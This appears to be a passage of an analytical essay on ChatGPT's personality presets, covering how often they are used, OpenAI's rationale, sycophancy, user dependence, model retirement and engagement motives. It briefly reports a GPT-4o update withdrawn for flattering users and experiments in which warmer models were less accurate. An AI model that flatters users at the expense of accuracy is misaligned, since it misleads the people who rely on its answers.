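GPT-4o was also no longer the default, so some people who would have preferred it may not have bothered to select it. Measuring preference would require something like a trial in which the same people use GPT-4o and a newer model set to Friendly for a few weeks each, without knowing which is which.

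Public information about the use of presets is even thinner. Komando writes that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings, and haverin, in *OpenAI’s Goblins*, makes the same claim about the personality menu. Both claims are plausible, since people often leave settings alone, but neither writer gives a figure, and neither do OpenAI's announcements of the presets. In its report on the goblins, OpenAI attributes 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses to Nerdy, but this doesn't show how many people used it, and there are no similar figures to show whether Friendly is more popular than Efficient.

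A count of people who had switched presets could also overstate demand, because OpenAI has advertised the menu. Arora (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Now Lets Indian Users Pick From Eight Personality Presets* that a pop-up on ChatGPT's website invited users to "Try a new personality". Some people who accepted would have been only briefly curious. The share still using a preset a month later would be a better measure of demand.

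Reviews don't supply the missing evidence. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* is enthusiastic, but it is mainly a guide to the settings and doesn't describe a test behind the "10x". It also says presets don't affect accuracy, without reporting any check.

### OpenAI's case for presets

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, made the company's fullest argument for presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, published when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Simo wrote that with more than 800 million users, ChatGPT could no longer have a single manner for everyone. OpenAI's research had found that some people want extremely direct, neutral answers, while others want empathy and conversation.

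Two readers who commented on her post would probably each be irritated by a default designed for the other. One thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend, credited it with helping them recover from psychological abuse, and hoped OpenAI would let adults decide how to relate to it. The other wanted consistency from tools and pushback from humans, and didn't think AI should be compared to a human relationship.

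Simo also argued that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings or a blank box. OpenAI based the November presets on how people were already steering ChatGPT, so a user who would never think to write a custom instruction can get much the same effect by choosing Efficient.

A preset is also a visible choice that is easy to reverse. A user who selects Cynical knows that they have changed ChatGPT's manner and can change it back in seconds. When OpenAI adjusts Default, everyone who has never opened the menu gets the new manner without asking for it. But OpenAI can withdraw a style, as it did with Nerdy, and switching back doesn't undo a decision made on a preset's advice.

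Simo's own account of what people want weakens the argument for presets. She wrote that most people need both directness and empathy at different times, and want one assistant that adapts, not "different personas or split personalities". But a preset applies to every chat, so someone who wants sympathy about a divorce and brevity about a spreadsheet needs a default that adapts to the subject. Presets are more useful to people who want roughly the same manner all the time.

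Simo also wrote that personalisation would not be helpful if it only reinforced people's worldview or told them what they wanted to hear. She said that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would clearly be a bad idea. She also wanted OpenAI to watch for people whose attachment to a model came at the expense of their relationships or well-being, cases she described as extremely rare.

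She did not say where the line should be, and called this one of the central questions in OpenAI's internal debates. The controls released the following month are at least consistent with what she wrote, because users can turn up warmth but have no control for agreement.

### Choosing to be flattered

People who can choose an assistant's manner may choose one that flatters them, even if no preset is labeled that way. haverin describes Friendly as taking "a softer line on disagreement" and complimenting an idea before mentioning its problems. This is his impression, not a measurement, but many people would enjoy such an assistant for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its advice.

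GPT-4o's history gives the objection some weight. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and thousands of people later campaigned to keep the model. But they rarely said that flattery attracted them. The most common reasons in Wu's count were trust and a continuing relationship (37% of posts with a stated reason) and the style and quality of its replies (31%). A critic could answer that people may mistake skilful flattery for being understood.

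OpenAI can reply that the menu also includes Candid and Cynical, and that its honesty rules apply to every style. Without the menu, people who dislike praise would also have to accept however much Default gives. But the experiments in which warmth made models less accurate suggest that a developer can unintentionally produce a model that flatters users, though none of them tested Friendly itself.

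### Warmth and dependence

A warm preset could also make people rely on ChatGPT more than is good for them. Many people may be at risk. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans reported using chatbots for personal matters, such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. The Decoder wrote that making replies more human-like after the trouble with GPT-4o was "bold, irresponsible, or unnecessary", depending on one's perspective.

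There is good evidence that some users become attached to a chatbot's manner and suffer when it changes. Among the ChatGPT posts in which De Freitas and his colleagues found attachment-related loss, about 15% also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses, and De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly than people who post on Reddit. OpenAI also faces wrongful-death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, but the allegations are about a model rather than a preset.

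De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself. He told Boles it can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, but it also leaves them exposed to the company's decisions. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought socially ostracised or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. She also warned that some users could grieve its loss as they would a friend's.

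None of this shows that selecting Friendly makes a person more dependent. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a warm style, and De Freitas suspects that both users' circumstances and the apps' design contribute. A trial could separate these causes by randomly assigning people to a warm or neutral style and tracking their well-being and contact with others.

Removing warmth also has risks. In both cases De Freitas studied, users became distressed after an update took away something they valued. A company worried about dependence would therefore do better to limit warmth from the start, or reduce it gradually, than to remove it overnight.

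### Control over tone and control over the model

Critics also object that a choice of tone distracts from more important choices that users don't get. OpenAI decides which models exist, which one is the default, what rules it follows and when it disappears. In a #keep4o post reproduced by Lai, a user complained, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." If most people never open the menu, OpenAI also decides how ChatGPT talks to most of its users, because it writes the Default preset.

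A warmth control doesn't meet either of two common demands from campaigners in Wu's data. Among the posts that made a demand, 46% called for accountability, such as explaining major changes or responding to users' concerns, and 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o.

OpenAI says that retiring old models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use. Running every model forever would be expensive, and some control over tone is better than none. The campaign is also evidence against the claim that the menu is a distraction, since supporters were still demanding a say over the model months after the new controls arrived. The menu might distract people who care less, but there is no data behind that part of the objection.

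How much notice users get before a model is retired is a more practical test of how much say they have. Platformer argued in August 2025 that people deserve at least several months to switch models. In its GPT-5.1 announcement, OpenAI promised "plenty of advance notice" of retirements, and it kept GPT-5 available to paying users for three months. GPT-4o's users got 15 days' notice, although they had known since August that OpenAI wanted to withdraw the model eventually.

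### Mistaking bluntness for truth

A user may trust a blunt answer more because the speaker seems to have risked something by giving it. This makes some sense among people, since a friend who criticises your business plan risks an argument. A harsh answer from ChatGPT involves no such risk, and it can be just as wrong as a kind one.

Descriptions of the presets encourage the mistake. haverin calls Candid "Direct, honest", which could suggest that the other styles are less so. He also writes that Cynical treats claims more warily, and Tom's Guide describes it as a style that "questions assumptions". OpenAI promises sarcasm from Cynical, but not better scrutiny of evidence. Both writers seem to have mistaken a sceptical voice for sceptical judgement.

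A user who wants criticism has a reason to choose a blunt style such as Candid, and the cold models in the warmth experiments made fewer mistakes than the warm ones. A warning can still be wrong, though. The two descriptions show that the confusion occurs, but not how common it is or whether it leads people to accept false answers.

### Presets as a way to keep people talking

Futurism suggested that OpenAI had added its new personality options "seemingly to ensure its users stay hooked". The motive is plausible, since some users cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-4o, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to offer other personalities. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* also reported in March 2026 that Altman had publicly agreed that ChatGPT's "humanity" is its most distinctive feature.

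But a company can have a commercial motive for offering something that benefits users, and much of OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection. The Efficient preset is supposed to shorten replies. OpenAI also cut back the teaser phrases that TechRadar described as designed to prolong conversations, and it retired GPT-4o despite users' threats to cancel. The objection is stronger against Grok's companions, which have relationship levels and notifications.

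Futurism offers no data on whether presets increase use, and higher use alone wouldn't settle the matter. People might return more often because Professional saves them time at work, or because Friendly has become their main company in the evening. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how long people talk under each style, what they talk about, and whether they say a week later that they are glad they spent the time.
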